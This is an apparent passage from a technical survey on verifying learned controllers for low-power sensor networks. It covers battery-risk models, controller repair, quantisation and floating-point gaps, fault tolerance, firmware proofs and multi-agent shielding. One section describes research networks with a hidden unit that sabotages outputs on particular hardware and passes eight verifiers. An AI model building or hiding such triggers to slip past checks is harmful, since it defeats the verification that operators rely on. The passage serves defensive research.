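Hermanns and colleagues calculated the risk that the battery of a real small satellite, GOMX-1, would run flat within a year, though the satellite had no learned policy. Their battery model separates charge that is available immediately from charge that becomes available gradually. They took the satellite's typical loads from its flight records and treated the order of its tasks as random. With a battery of 1,250 milliampere-hours, a quarter of the real capacity, the risk was 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. With 625 milliampere-hours, it was 3.65 percent, about 200 million times as high. A small error in estimating how much charge a battery can still hold may therefore matter far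 more than the precision of the calculation.

The satellite also has a much more regular supply of energy than a node on the ground. The model assumes 66 minutes of charging in every 99-minute orbit. Cloud cover is irregular, and dark days tend to come together. Suppose one day in ten is dark. If days are independent, the chance that a year contains four dark days in a row is about 3 percent. If a dark day has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another, the chance is about 90 percent, although the average number of dark days is the same. A Markov chain can represent this if its state includes whether the previous day was dark. Otherwise, it would greatly underestimate the risk of a long dark spell.

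Continuous quantities are also difficult to handle, because the chain needs a finite number of states. In one of Bacci's experiments, listing every state to three decimal places became impractical beyond six steps. Bacci instead groups nearby states and calculates an upper limit on the probability of failure from each group. The method also allows for actions that fail to take effect, which would suit the Jindo network, where some of the gateway's orders never arrive.

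### Repairing a controller that fails

When a proof fails, the operator has a controller that may be unsafe and a description of how it might go wrong. Blocking the last action before the violation is often too late. If a stormwater pond is nearly full when a cloudburst begins, opening the valve may no longer prevent a flood, and the controller should have opened it that morning. Retraining may correct this mistake, but it changes the policy everywhere and can introduce new mistakes.

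Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, present ReachECO, a method that uses the failed proof to find an earlier correction:

1. Compute the reachable set forwards, one step at a time, until some states could lead to a violation at the next step.
2. For those states, look for another action that avoids it.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for an action after which the controller can stay safe for two steps. Continue backwards in this way, towards the start if necessary.
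4. Choose a set of corrections that are compatible with one another and change the original policy as little as the search allows.
5. Resume the forward computation from the earliest step that the corrections affect.

During the search, ReachECO also marks as forbidden any state from which no available action can prevent a later violation. It stops when the reachable set no longer grows, when it reaches a chosen number of steps, or when it cannot find a repair. The deep-sleep rule in the battery example is the kind of repair it would look for.

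The method relies on an unusual type of policy. *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) builds it as a circuit of Boolean logic, which operates on bits that are either 0 or 1. The circuit compares each input with 63 thresholds and produces one bit per threshold, set to 1 if the input has reached it. These bits pass through two layers of 1,024 small tables. Each table reads six bits and outputs one. For each action, the circuit counts how many of the final bits are 1 and converts the count into a setting, such as a braking force. Training determines what the tables contain and how they are connected.

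The 63 thresholds divide each input into 64 ranges, so the inputs form a grid of cells. The policy takes the same action throughout each cell, so a verifier can look up the action instead of estimating a neural network's output over a range. A policy with one input has 64 cells and a policy with four has about 17 million, but the verifier only needs to check the cells that the system can reach.

Exact repairs are possible for the same reason. A small additional circuit detects a faulty cell from its threshold bits and adds a stored correction to the output. In every other cell it adds zero, so the rest of the policy stays bit-for-bit identical. Unlike a shield, which checks actions while the controller runs, the repair requires no safety calculations on the device.

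These policies seem to lose little performance in most cases. In Kresse and Lampert's tests, they matched ordinary neural networks on four of five simulated robots, but scored only about 7,500 on the fifth, the half-cheetah, compared with 11,500 for the ordinary network. Kresse and Lampert estimate that a decision takes about two nanojoules on a configurable chip, assuming 100 million decisions a second. The chip draws about 0.2 watts while it runs, which is more than the whole Jindo node draws when idle. A node that decides eight times a day would have to switch the chip off between decisions, or run the tables as software on its microcontroller. The tables would take up 16 kB, plus the list of connections.

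Kresse and colleagues prove three things about ReachECO. If it returns a repaired controller, that controller is safe in the model for the stated number of steps, or forever if the reachable set has stopped growing. The search always ends. And if a suitable repair exists among the actions it tries, ReachECO finds one, provided that the approximations are precise enough to confirm the repair and the solver doesn't run out of time. They tested it on three simulated tasks:

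| Task | Controllers proved safe | Time for proof and repair | Cells changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car without hitting it | 5 of 5 | about 19 seconds | about 13% |
| Docking | 3 of 3 | 15 to 65 minutes | 0, 5 and 3,309 |
| Steering a car past two obstacles | 1 of 1 | 42 seconds | 39 |

In the car-following task, the repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. Kresse and colleagues also retrained the original controllers for another 200,000 steps with a method that rewards safe behaviour, but none of the retrained controllers was safe in every test. One docking controller had been safe in only 76 percent of test runs, and ReachECO corrected it by changing less than a thousandth of a percent of its cells. The docking proofs had to cover more than 850 steps, which would be about 106 days for a node that decides every three hours.

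The steering controller had completed 1,000 test runs without a collision, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. Test runs almost never entered some of the cells that ReachECO then changed. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the tests missed a rare failure or the verifier's over-approximation produced a false alarm. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that a search for failures can find faults but can't guarantee that there are none. If the repair changes as few as 39 cells, an operator may reasonably accept it without knowing which explanation is right.

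Nobody appears to have applied ReachECO to a sensor node. A single node's battery should be an easier problem than docking, since its charge is one number that changes by simple arithmetic. Kresse and colleagues consider systems with many more variables the most important remaining challenge, and a network whose nodes share one policy is such a system.

### Proofs about a model

All these methods prove something about a model of the environment, and the real environment may behave differently. Marzari and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, because most methods assume that the environment's behaviour is known or closely approximated, while real conditions change. The batteries in the Iceland nodes, for example, supplied much less than their rated capacity. A mathematically correct proof based on that rating could have concluded that the nodes would run for years longer than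 their batteries allowed. Tran and colleagues checked their car model carefully, but against a driving simulator, so their proof applies to real cars only to the extent that the simulator matches them.

A safety proof can use a model that doesn't predict the environment exactly. The battery proof needed only a lower limit on each day's sunlight, not a weather forecast, and it covers every sequence of days that respects the limit. A designer who is unsure of the limit can lower it, but this makes the node more cautious, because a policy that must survive ten dark days in any month can't use much energy in the other twenty.

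Bacci uses models in which each probability is a range, and computes the worst result the ranges allow. A range reflects uncertainty better than a single figure, but it may not be very informative. If an engineer knows only that one day in ten is dark, and that the chance of a dark day being followed by another is between 10 and 50 percent, the chance of a four-day dark spell within a year is between 3 and 90 percent. In that case, better weather records would help more than a better verifier.

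Another reply is that a proof's assumptions are explicit, so they can be checked. An engineer can compare "never more than three dark days" with solar records, and a node can measure its own harvest and report when the assumption fails. Tests also depend on assumptions about the weather, but these are often hidden in the choice of test days. The records still have to be long enough to include rare events. Jeong and colleagues used about five years of solar data, and an event that happens on average once in 20 years has a 77 percent chance of not occurring in that time.

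These replies work better for energy than for radio. A battery can drain only so fast, and the sun always returns to recharge it. Interference has no such limits. A jammer could block every message for a month, so no policy can guarantee delivery unless the model restricts the jammer, and the operator usually can't enforce that restriction. Dimmer, the policy that sets how many times nodes repeat messages, never uses more than eight repetitions, however bad the interference gets. A limit on its energy use would therefore be much easier to prove than a delivery rate.

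## Does a proof survive the move to the device?

The proofs described so far are about a policy written as a mathematical formula. A node or gateway instead runs a compiled program, which works with rounded numbers on a particular chip and depends on other code to read sensors and keep time. Any of these differences can make the device take an action that the proof ruled out.

### Quantisation

Quantisation stores and computes a policy's numbers with few bits so that the policy fits a small processor. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, which might run from −1 to just under 1 in steps of 1/128. Suppose a policy like Dimmer's scores "keep N" at 0.502 and "lower N" at 0.501, where N is the number of times nodes repeat a message. The original network keeps N. On the device, both scores become 64/128, or 0.5, and most programs then choose the action listed first. If that is "lower N",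 the device can violate a requirement that a verifier correctly proved for the original network. Dimmer's own arithmetic, which uses two decimal places, would also turn both scores into 0.50.

The proof carries over if the permitted action always outscores the forbidden one by more than rounding could change the scores. Rounding a weight to two decimal places changes it by up to 0.005. Each hidden unit in Dimmer adds a constant and 31 weighted inputs, with each input between −1 and 1, so its result could be off by up to 32 × 0.005 = 0.16. If the 30 weights leading to an action have an average size of 0.3 (an invented figure), the action's score could be off by up to 30 × 0.3 × 0.16 = 1.44. A round earns at most 1 point, so few proofs would have that much margin. Most of these errors would cancel in practice, but a proof must cover the worst case.

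Giving the verifier the rounded weights is better, because they are exact numbers themselves. That leaves only the error from rounding during the calculation, and its size depends on the code. Multiplying two numbers with two decimal places gives a product with four. A hidden unit loses less than 0.01 if the program adds up all the products before cutting the total back to two places, but the loss could approach 0.31 if it cuts each of the 31 products first. Adding first is more accurate, but the total may not fit in a 16-bit integer, whose maximum of 32,767 stands for 3.2767 at four decimal places. A larger total usually wraps around to a negative number.

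Specialised verifiers model the integer arithmetic itself. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) explains that methods for standard networks are not sound for quantised ones, so they can report a proof for a property that fails. It also shows that the quantised problem is PSPACE-hard, which most researchers believe makes it harder than the NP-complete problem for standard networks. Its method uses three techniques to speed up a constraint solver. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) instead uses integer linear programming, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also uses integer linear programming, and adds a quick search for counterexamples and bounds that shrink the problem. Its method verified quantised perception networks, which interpret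 images, and scaled better than earlier methods. Even an image of 28 by 28 pixels gives a network 784 inputs, so Dimmer's network, with 31 inputs and 30 hidden units, is probably within reach, although the number of inputs is only a rough guide to difficulty.

Some policies have so few possible inputs that an engineer can run the finished program on all of them and doesn't need a verifier. If a policy reads the battery level and the light level as 8-bit numbers, plus the hour of the day, it has 256 × 256 × 24, or about 1.6 million, possible inputs. At Dimmer's 90 milliseconds per decision, testing them all on the node would take about 39 hours, and the test would cover the effects of rounding, tie-breaking and compilation. The circuit controllers of Kresse and colleagues also avoid most differences between the verified controller and the deployed one, because the verifier and the chip use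 the same Boolean circuit, without floating-point multiplication.

### Rounding and the order of sums

Gateways and many newer nodes use floating-point arithmetic, which stores a number as a limited number of significant digits and a power of two. The common 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, but not the next whole number, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0. In the 64-bit format the answer is 1. The result also depends on the order of operations, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in either format.

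Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit this. They started with a network that recognises handwritten digits, with two layers of image filters and a layer of 100 units. They then added a unit that computes a sum like the one above and makes the network give wrong answers if the result indicates a certain kind of hardware or software. One version recognised 98.11 percent of test images with 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent with 32-bit arithmetic. Another, with the graphics processor and software unchanged, scored 0.11 percent when given one image at a time and 98.11 percent when given ten, because the software added the numbers in a different order.

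Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on the first 100 images. All eight missed the flaw that depends on precision and the best hidden of the three that depend on order, though no machine in the experiment triggered the second. The verifiers had checked the formula over real numbers, where neither flaw exists.

An honestly trained policy is unlikely to contain such a unit, so the immediate lesson is for operators who install a policy from a supplier they don't fully trust. But Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, also found inputs for which a verifier's guarantee was false in an existing network they had not altered. In an ordinary policy, I expect this to matter mainly where two actions have nearly equal scores.

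Small nodes have an advantage here because a simple microcontroller carries out instructions one at a time in a fixed order, while a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds hold for the running network if the verifier exactly follows the device's order of operations, precision and rounding. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which Dimmer uses, as promising because its rounding error has a known limit. The engineer still has to get the order of operations from the compiled program, since some settings let the compiler rearrange sums for speed.

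### Late decisions, lost power and wrong units

A closed-loop proof usually assumes that the controller decides on time. The invented battery policy described earlier chooses a duty cycle of 20 or 10 percent each morning, and its proof showed that the morning charge never falls below 5.05 Wh. Suppose the charge is at that minimum when the program hangs, leaving the duty cycle at the previous day's 20 percent. After another dull day, the battery holds 5.05 + 1.1 − 2.05 = 4.10 Wh, which is below the proven minimum. Five such days in a row would take it to 0.30 Wh, below the 10 percent charge limit of 1.11 Wh.

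The designer can prevent this by making each setting expire. If no new decision arrives within 24 hours, a hardware timer restarts the program with a duty cycle of 10 percent. At that setting the node gains a little charge even on the dullest day in the model, so a missed decision can no longer take the node out of the proven range.

Radio protocols have much tighter deadlines. Poirot gives the limits for floods like Dimmer's. Identical packets must start within 0.5 microseconds of each other. Different packets may start up to 160 microseconds apart if one signal is at least 3 decibels (about two times) more powerful. Two clocks whose speeds differ by 40 parts per million, which is normal for cheap crystals, drift apart by 0.5 microseconds in 12.5 milliseconds and by 160 microseconds in a four-second round. Nodes can avoid most of this drift by timing each repetition from the packet they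 just received. But 0.5 microseconds is only two cycles of Dimmer's 4 MHz processor, so even a brief interruption could spoil a repetition. The policy would then receive a report of lost packets and might respond as if interference had caused them.

A solar node can also lose power halfway through a calculation. A node with a frozen policy can start again, provided that the proof's starting states include whatever state the program assumes after a restart. A node that is still learning may have written only half of a new table. If it has room for two tables, it can keep the old one until the new one is complete and has passed a checksum test. A checksum is a short number computed from the data that reveals most accidental changes.

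Every proof may still hold even if the code that scales sensor readings contains errors. Dimmer's code gives any reception rate below 50 percent the lowest value. If a programmer supplied 0.97 where the code expects 97, a node with excellent reception would appear to have almost none. The policy would probably raise N and keep it high, draining batteries throughout the network without violating the requirement not to lower N under heavy loss. To find such errors, an engineer can feed the same raw readings to the device and the simulator and compare the actions, though this misses any mistake that both contain.

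### Faults in memory

Radiation or an unstable power supply can flip a bit in memory, and the effect depends greatly on which bit flips. With two decimal places, Dimmer would store a weight of 0.25 as the integer 25. Flipping the lowest bit changes the weight to 0.24, while flipping the second-highest of the 16 bits changes it to 164.09.

In *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021), Wan, Anwar and colleagues injected such faults into small policies that cross a simulated grid to a goal while avoiding traps. The policies were Q-learning tables and neural networks with 8-bit values, and the researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times. A fault that affected only one step did negligible damage, because later moves could make up for a wrong one. A fault that stayed in memory did much more. *FRL-FI* (2022) found the same difference when several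 agents shared one policy. Likewise, a sensor node can recover from one badly timed sleep, but it may not recover from one wrong command to a valve.

The effect of a permanent fault, in which a bit sticks at one value, also depended on that value. In the neural networks, bits stuck at 0 during training hardly mattered up to an error rate of 0.7 percent, while bits stuck at 1 ruined training at 0.2 percent. The weights contained about seven times as many 0s as 1s, so a bit stuck at 1 was more likely to change a weight, and often made a small weight large.

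Wan and colleagues therefore added a range check. After training, they recorded the lowest and highest values in each layer and widened this range by 10 percent. The program skipped any calculation that involved a value outside the range. The check doubled the success rate on the grid and increased a simulated drone's safe flying distance by 39 percent, while adding less than 3 percent to the running time. It would catch a weight of 164.09 but miss one of 0.24, which is probably harmless.

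Policies that learn on the device are more exposed to faults, because a fault can become part of what they learn. In *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026) ran Q-learning on a microcontroller, using a 16-cell grid with four possible moves, and disturbed the supply voltage or clock for a few cycles at chosen moments. Some disturbances reliably forced one particular move. Others produced a number that matched no move, so the code that carries out moves should reject any number outside the permitted list. The attacks were deliberate, and the program signalled when to inject each fault, which an unmodified node would not do. The results therefore don't show how often such faults occur in the field.

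The most damaging faults wrote infinity or NaN into memory. NaN, short for "not a number", is the floating-point result of an impossible calculation, and any sum that includes it is also NaN. Slooff and colleagues simulated the aftermath by inserting wrong values, one at a time, into a version with 16 weights per action, and letting it learn for up to 600 more attempts at the task:

| Inserted value | Cases | Policy stayed optimal | Policy recovered | Policy did not recover |
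|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary number, even a huge one | 91 | 68 | 23 | 0 |
| Infinity or NaN | 39 | 9 | 2 | 28 |

In a simulated traffic-light controller, one infinite value made the total waiting time 148 times as long, although it corrupted less than 4 percent of the table.

Keeping three copies of the table and taking a majority vote corrected the faults injected into the traffic controller, although a disturbance could still halt the device. All three copies also use the same reward, so a wrong reward corrupts them all. In the grid task, an update took 1,938 processor cycles instead of 749, which hardly matters for a node that decides every 15 minutes. Memory is the greater problem. The 25 kB table in Fraternali and colleagues' building sensors would grow to 75 kB, which is more memory than many small nodes have.

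A range check uses fewer resources. In that building system, no reward exceeds 3 and the discount factor is 0.99, so no correct entry can exceed 3 / (1 − 0.99) = 300. The program could reject any update that is above this limit or not a number (NaN). Integers cannot represent infinity or NaN, but a flipped bit can still produce a large wrong value.

### Verified firmware

Firmware is the software installed on a device, including the code around the policy. Proving properties of such code used to take experts years, but AI has made it much faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI company and its partner Theorem used the model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started with existing fuzz tests, which run a library on many random inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned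 each test's expected outcome into a statement about every input.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs, given any input under 64 MB, end normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and Rocq, a separate proof checker, confirmed them. All the programs were compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors that includes some microcontrollers. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

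These proofs are about the compiled program rather than its source code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, points out that this means nobody has to trust the compiler. For a learned controller, working from the compiled program would also establish the order in which the device adds numbers.

Sensor firmware would need a somewhat different model, because the libraries ran as single-threaded programs under a simulated Linux. Many nodes have no such operating system, and their radios and timers can interrupt the program at almost any point. The 64 MB limit would not be a problem, since Dimmer's node has 10 kB of working memory. With a suitable model, a memory-safety proof could show that no packet, however malformed, can make the gateway overwrite its policy's weights.

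Such a proof would not catch the confusion between 0.97 and 97, because the program runs normally and returns a valid action. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. For a controller, it would be more useful to prove that the compiled code scales every reading correctly and returns the same action as the quantised network that the verifier checked. This would connect the proof about the policy to the program on the device. There is a precedent for proving more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard.

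Proofs of this kind assume that the processor works as modelled, so a flipped bit or a voltage disturbance can still make the device behave in ways the proof rules out. They also cover the code around the policy and do not show that the policy makes good choices. Firmware with a complete proof would still carry out a Terracorder schedule that wakes the recorder every half hour and misses nearly every bird.

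## What changes when many nodes act together?

A node can have a proven policy, correct code and working hardware and still belong to a network that fails. Each controller's environment includes the other controllers. If a node goes to sleep, its neighbours may lose a relay or a backup sensor, and if it repeats its messages more often, it leaves less airtime for the other nodes. A proof about a single node covers these effects only if its assumptions about the other nodes are true, and those nodes may be learning, asleep or broken.

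### The number of combinations

Without interference, each Dimmer node ends up either repeating messages or staying quiet. Poirot and Landsiedel ran Dimmer on two networks, the larger of which had 48 nodes and therefore 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 280 trillion. Trying each one for a single one-second round would take about nine million years. The Jindo Bridge gateway chooses one of three modes for each of 112 nodes, which gives about 10⁵³ combinations of orders. A verifier would also have to track the batteries, and with only ten charge levels per node, the network has 30¹¹² possible states, or about 10¹⁶⁵, far too many for a model checker to list.

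Poirot and Landsiedel rejected dividing Dimmer's network into small groups and checking each one separately, because distant parts of a network can depend on the same bottleneck node. On a long bridge, for example, a node near the middle might be the only link between the two ends. If it stops transmitting, its neighbours may still receive everything, while the far end loses contact with the gateway.

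### Learning against a moving target

The proof that Q-learning finds the best policy assumes that the probability of each outcome of an action in a given state stays the same. This assumption fails when a node's neighbours are also learning.

Millar and colleagues proposed a cooperative version of Terracorder, the wildlife recorder, with a reward that subtracts points whenever more than one recorder detects the same call. Suppose two recorders can hear the same 40 calls in an hour. As calculated earlier, a recorder that listens alone scores about 28. If both listen and each loses one point per duplicated call, each scores about −12. A recorder that sleeps scores about 0.

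Each of the two recorders should listen if the other sleeps, and sleep if the other listens. But if both listen on Monday and each adjusts to what the other did, both will sleep on Tuesday and listen again on Wednesday. In practice, Q-learning changes its estimates gradually and makes some random choices, which may break the cycle but aren't guaranteed to.

If all the nodes experimented at once, a node could not determine whether its own silence or another node's had caused a lost packet. Dimmer avoids most of this problem by letting only one node learn at a time. Poirot and Landsiedel also made each node reset its weight for staying quiet to the starting value when packets go missing while it is trying to stay quiet. The nodes take their turns in a scrambled order because those that go early are more likely to end up quiet, and scrambling keeps them from clustering in one place.

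The network may never settle on one set of repeating nodes, because many different sets can work and Dimmer can drift from one to another. Poirot and Landsiedel accept this because it lets the network adapt when nodes join or leave. However, the arrangement that was tested may no longer be in use a few days later.

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) train controllers in a stricter order. Each controller trains only after those it depends on have finished, and then stays fixed. It therefore trains under the conditions it will meet in use. The method fails if two controllers depend on each other, as the recorders do.

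### Two recorders that rely on each other

Suppose the owner of the two recorders trains A while B listens from 5 to 7 a.m., then trains B while A listens during the same hours. Each recorder learns to sleep during those hours, since listening would only produce duplicates. Each policy passes its test because the other recorder captures every call. When the owner installs both policies, both recorders sleep and neither records the dawn chorus.

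Taking turns solves this problem. A listens from 5 to 6 and B from 6 to 7, so they find all the calls with half the wake-ups. Then B's battery fails. A still sleeps from 6 to 7, because its policy learned that B covers that hour. With 40 calls in each hour, the results are:

| Situation | Listening from 5 to 6 | Listening from 6 to 7 | Calls found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always listen | A and B | A and B | 80 |
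| Trained separately | nobody | nobody | about 0 |
| Taking turns | A | B | 80 |
| Taking turns, B has failed | A | nobody | about 40 |
| Both always listen, B has failed | A | A | 80 |

Recorders that take turns save energy by giving up the spare coverage that would have made B's failure harmless. Tests with two healthy recorders would not reveal this loss, since the first and third rows have the same result.

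In Millar and colleagues' proposal, recorders take turns, rotating every hour. After detecting a call, a recorder also sends its neighbours a short radio ping containing a coded summary of the sound, so that they can identify duplicates. Millar and colleagues expect the recorders to adapt if a neighbour breaks down and its pings stop, but they tested only the scheduler for a single recorder. A recorder that detects no calls also sends no pings, so its neighbours can't easily distinguish a broken recorder from a quiet hour.

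### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way of writing down what each part of a system relies on. The notation ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ means that if assumption A is true, component C guarantees G. The two separately trained recorders satisfy these statements:

- ⟨B listens from 5 to 7⟩ recorder A ⟨someone is listening from 5 to 7⟩
- ⟨A listens from 5 to 7⟩ recorder B ⟨someone is listening from 5 to 7⟩

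Both statements are true even when both recorders are asleep, because neither recorder is guaranteed to do what the other relies on. Under the turn-taking schedule, A is guaranteed to listen from 5 to 6 and B from 6 to 7, whatever the other does, so the two guarantees together ensure full coverage.

Brorholt and colleagues rule out circular arguments by ordering the components. The first may assume nothing about the others, and each later one may rely only on the guarantees of earlier ones. This is sound, but it excludes some useful arrangements in which components rely on one another.

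Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show when a circular argument is also sound. Their method checks all the promises together:

1. Choose a promise for each component, and check that together they imply the requirement for the whole system.
2. List all the states in the model, and remove those in which a component has already broken its promise.
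3. For each remaining state, look for a set of permitted actions for each component such that every combination of them leads to a state still on the list. Remove the state if there are no such sets.
4. Repeat step 3 until the list stops shrinking. Accept the promises if the starting state is still on it.

The final list is an invariant, like the range of battery charges in the earlier example. Every permitted combination of actions leads from one state on the list to another, so no component can be the first to violate its guarantee. The components' guarantees can therefore depend on one another without any of them having to be established first.

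This proof still doesn't cover a flat battery in B, because the model assumes that B can always carry out its permitted actions. If the model allows B to fail at any moment, nobody can prove that B will listen from 6 to 7. The designer could instead have B send a short signal every ten minutes while it works, and have A start listening whenever it misses three in a row. The proof would then allow a gap of about half an hour after a failure. At the 80.9 percent delivery rate used earlier, three independent losses in a row have a probability of 0.7 percent. A would then listen while B is still working, which wastes some energy but loses no calls.

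Dimmer's coordinator cautiously treats a silent node as having received nothing, so it can't distinguish a node with a flat battery from a jammed one. Until the coordinator drops the dead node from the schedule, the policy may keep repetitions high and drain the other nodes' batteries. Poirot and Landsiedel mention that an operator can exclude some nodes from the calculation, but this could leave the area around those nodes unprotected against local interference.

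### Lost and late messages

Cooperation usually depends on messages, and some of them don't arrive. According to Poirot, good low-power protocols can lose as few as one message in a thousand. Dimmer's smaller network of 18 nodes sends 18 messages every four seconds, or about 389,000 a day, so even at that loss rate it would lose nearly 400 a day.

A lost order can leave two nodes in a combination that no policy chose. In Jeong and colleagues' simulation of the Jindo Bridge, an order has a 74 percent chance of reaching a node 300 metres away. Suppose two nodes at that distance are to swap roles, with the active one going to sleep and the sleeping one waking up:

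| Orders that arrive | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 55% | The nodes swap as planned |
| Only the order to wake | 19% | Both nodes are active |
| Only the order to sleep | 19% | Both nodes are asleep |
| Neither | 7% | Nothing changes |

In nearly one in five swaps, neither node measures anything until the next decision three hours later. The gateway can prevent this by waiting for the second node to confirm that it is awake before sending the first one to sleep. A lost message then leaves both nodes active, which uses more energy but leaves no gap in the measurements.

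Lost messages also distort learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Coexistence Management in LPWAN*, by Haque, Saifullah and Zhang, discusses an earlier design for nodes that use LoRa, a long-range radio technology for low-power devices. Each node learned its own radio settings and counted a transmission as successful if the gateway acknowledged it. When an acknowledgement is lost, the node lowers its estimate of a setting that worked and wastes energy sending the message again.

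Late messages are harder to fit into a proof. *VACS* (2026), which describes shields for teams of reasoning agents, assumes that agents act in lock-step rounds, and its guarantees don't cover agents that update at different times. Dimmer comes fairly close to lock-step, because a node that misses the schedule at the start of a round does not take part in that round. Nodes that set their own wake times, as Terracorder's do, would need a different proof.

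### Identical nodes under the same weather

Operators often install the same policy on every node, so any flaw in the policy is present on every node. Nodes can also fail together because they share the same weather. Suppose ten nodes watch the same part of a bridge and each has a 3 percent chance of having a flat battery on a given day. The chance that all ten are flat is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ if the failures are independent, but 3 percent if clouds always drain the batteries together.

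Suppose 112 nodes with full batteries follow the invented battery policy described earlier, which cuts a node's waking time from 20 to 10 percent when its charge is below 6 watt-hours. In a dark spell, all of them fall below the 10 percent charge limit on the seventh day. Nodes that are awake only 10 percent of the time from the start would last nine full days. If an operator put a third of the nodes on this constant schedule, the network would collect fewer measurements in good weather, but that third would keep working about three days longer than the rest.

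Jeong and colleagues' simulation varies the energy harvest between nodes by about 20 to 30 percent. But it does this by scaling one figure shared by the whole bridge, so the differences nearly disappear when there is almost no sun. They also reward wearing the batteries evenly, which makes sense for maintenance but probably makes the nodes more likely to run out of energy at the same time.

### One central policy or many local ones

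A central policy avoids some of these problems and makes others worse:

| | One policy at the gateway | A policy on every node |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | If the gateway fails, no node receives new decisions | One failed node does limited damage, unless others rely on it |
| Delay | Reports and orders both have to cross the radio network | A node can act at once, but only on what it knows |
| Proof | There is only one policy to check, but it has many inputs | Each policy is small, but the proof needs assumptions about the others |

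Some of the gateway outages described earlier lasted months, so nodes under central control need a safe setting to return to when commands stop arriving. Delay matters less in managing a battery than in responding to radio interference, which can start and end before Dimmer's coordinator has received enough reports to respond.

In their LoRa design, Haque and colleagues moved the learning from the nodes to the network's server, which has a record of the packets that arrived. They compared this with the earlier design in simulations of up to 400 nodes and in an indoor experiment with three. In a simulation with 100 nodes and 500 competing devices, each node used 43.5 joules, compared with 67.3 when the learning ran on the nodes. The improvement in packet reception ranged from about 2 percent when the competing traffic kept changing to 71 percent after a short training period. The comparison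 doesn't isolate the effect of central control, because the server also used a neural network instead of a table and timed acknowledgements better.

Central control also required extra work on timing. The server and the nodes have slightly different clocks, and a node can't keep its radio on while it waits for instructions. Haque and colleagues therefore have the server estimate each node's clock error and send every acknowledgement several times around the expected time.

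Dimmer combines both approaches. It uses a fixed central policy and lets nodes learn locally only when the channel is calm. When interference returns, every node goes back to repeating messages, which limits how long a bad local choice can last. A verifier can examine the central policy without modelling the local learning, but a proof about the whole network would have to include both.

### Verification and shields for teams

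The simplest way to verify a team is to check each policy separately for forbidden actions. Marzari and colleagues point out that these checks can run in parallel, but leave open when they are enough to ensure that the team is safe. They would not be enough for the two recorders, because either one can sleep without harm as long as the other is awake.

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) verified teams of five to seven simulated drones that send one another short messages. They replaced each drone's neural network with a decision tree that made the same choice 97.9 percent of the time. A model checker then calculated the chance that each pair of drones would collide. The sum over all pairs is an upper bound on the chance of any collision. For three drones, this sum was 0.12 percent, close to the 0.10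 percent they found by checking the whole team at once. For seven, it was 0.41 percent, compared with 0.38 percent in simulations of the original networks and a limit of 1 percent.

These figures are less certain than a proof because, while checking one pair, the model represents the other drones by statistics from 1,000 simulated runs. Farooq and Iqbal put the possible error at 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for the 21 pairs in a team of seven. They conclude that the total would still be under the 2 percent limit, but 0.41 plus 1.68 is 2.09 percent.

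The sum also grows quickly with the size of the team. With ten drones and a risk of 0.03 percent per pair, the sum is 1.35 percent. A network of 112 nodes has 6,216 pairs, and the same risk per pair would give a useless upper limit of 186 percent. Counting only pairs that can affect each other would lower this limit. But a gap in coverage may require five or six nodes to be asleep at once, so checking pairs would miss it.

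Some policies also keep a memory of earlier observations, which a verifier must account for. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a method for verifying such policies, including policies for teams that push a box together. The method estimates probabilities because exact solvers become too slow as the tasks grow.

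The same growth in combinations affects shields, which block or replace dangerous actions. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute one central shield for a line of three cars, two of them under learned control. After 12 hours, the computation was less than 3 percent complete. An easier version of the problem took 78 minutes, while separate shields for each car took 3 seconds.

No car can stop the one behind from hitting it, so a separate shield can't guarantee a car's safety without assumptions about the other cars. Brorholt and colleagues let each car assume that the car behind will keep its distance, which that car's own shield ensures. They then computed one shield in 6.5 seconds and used it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten.

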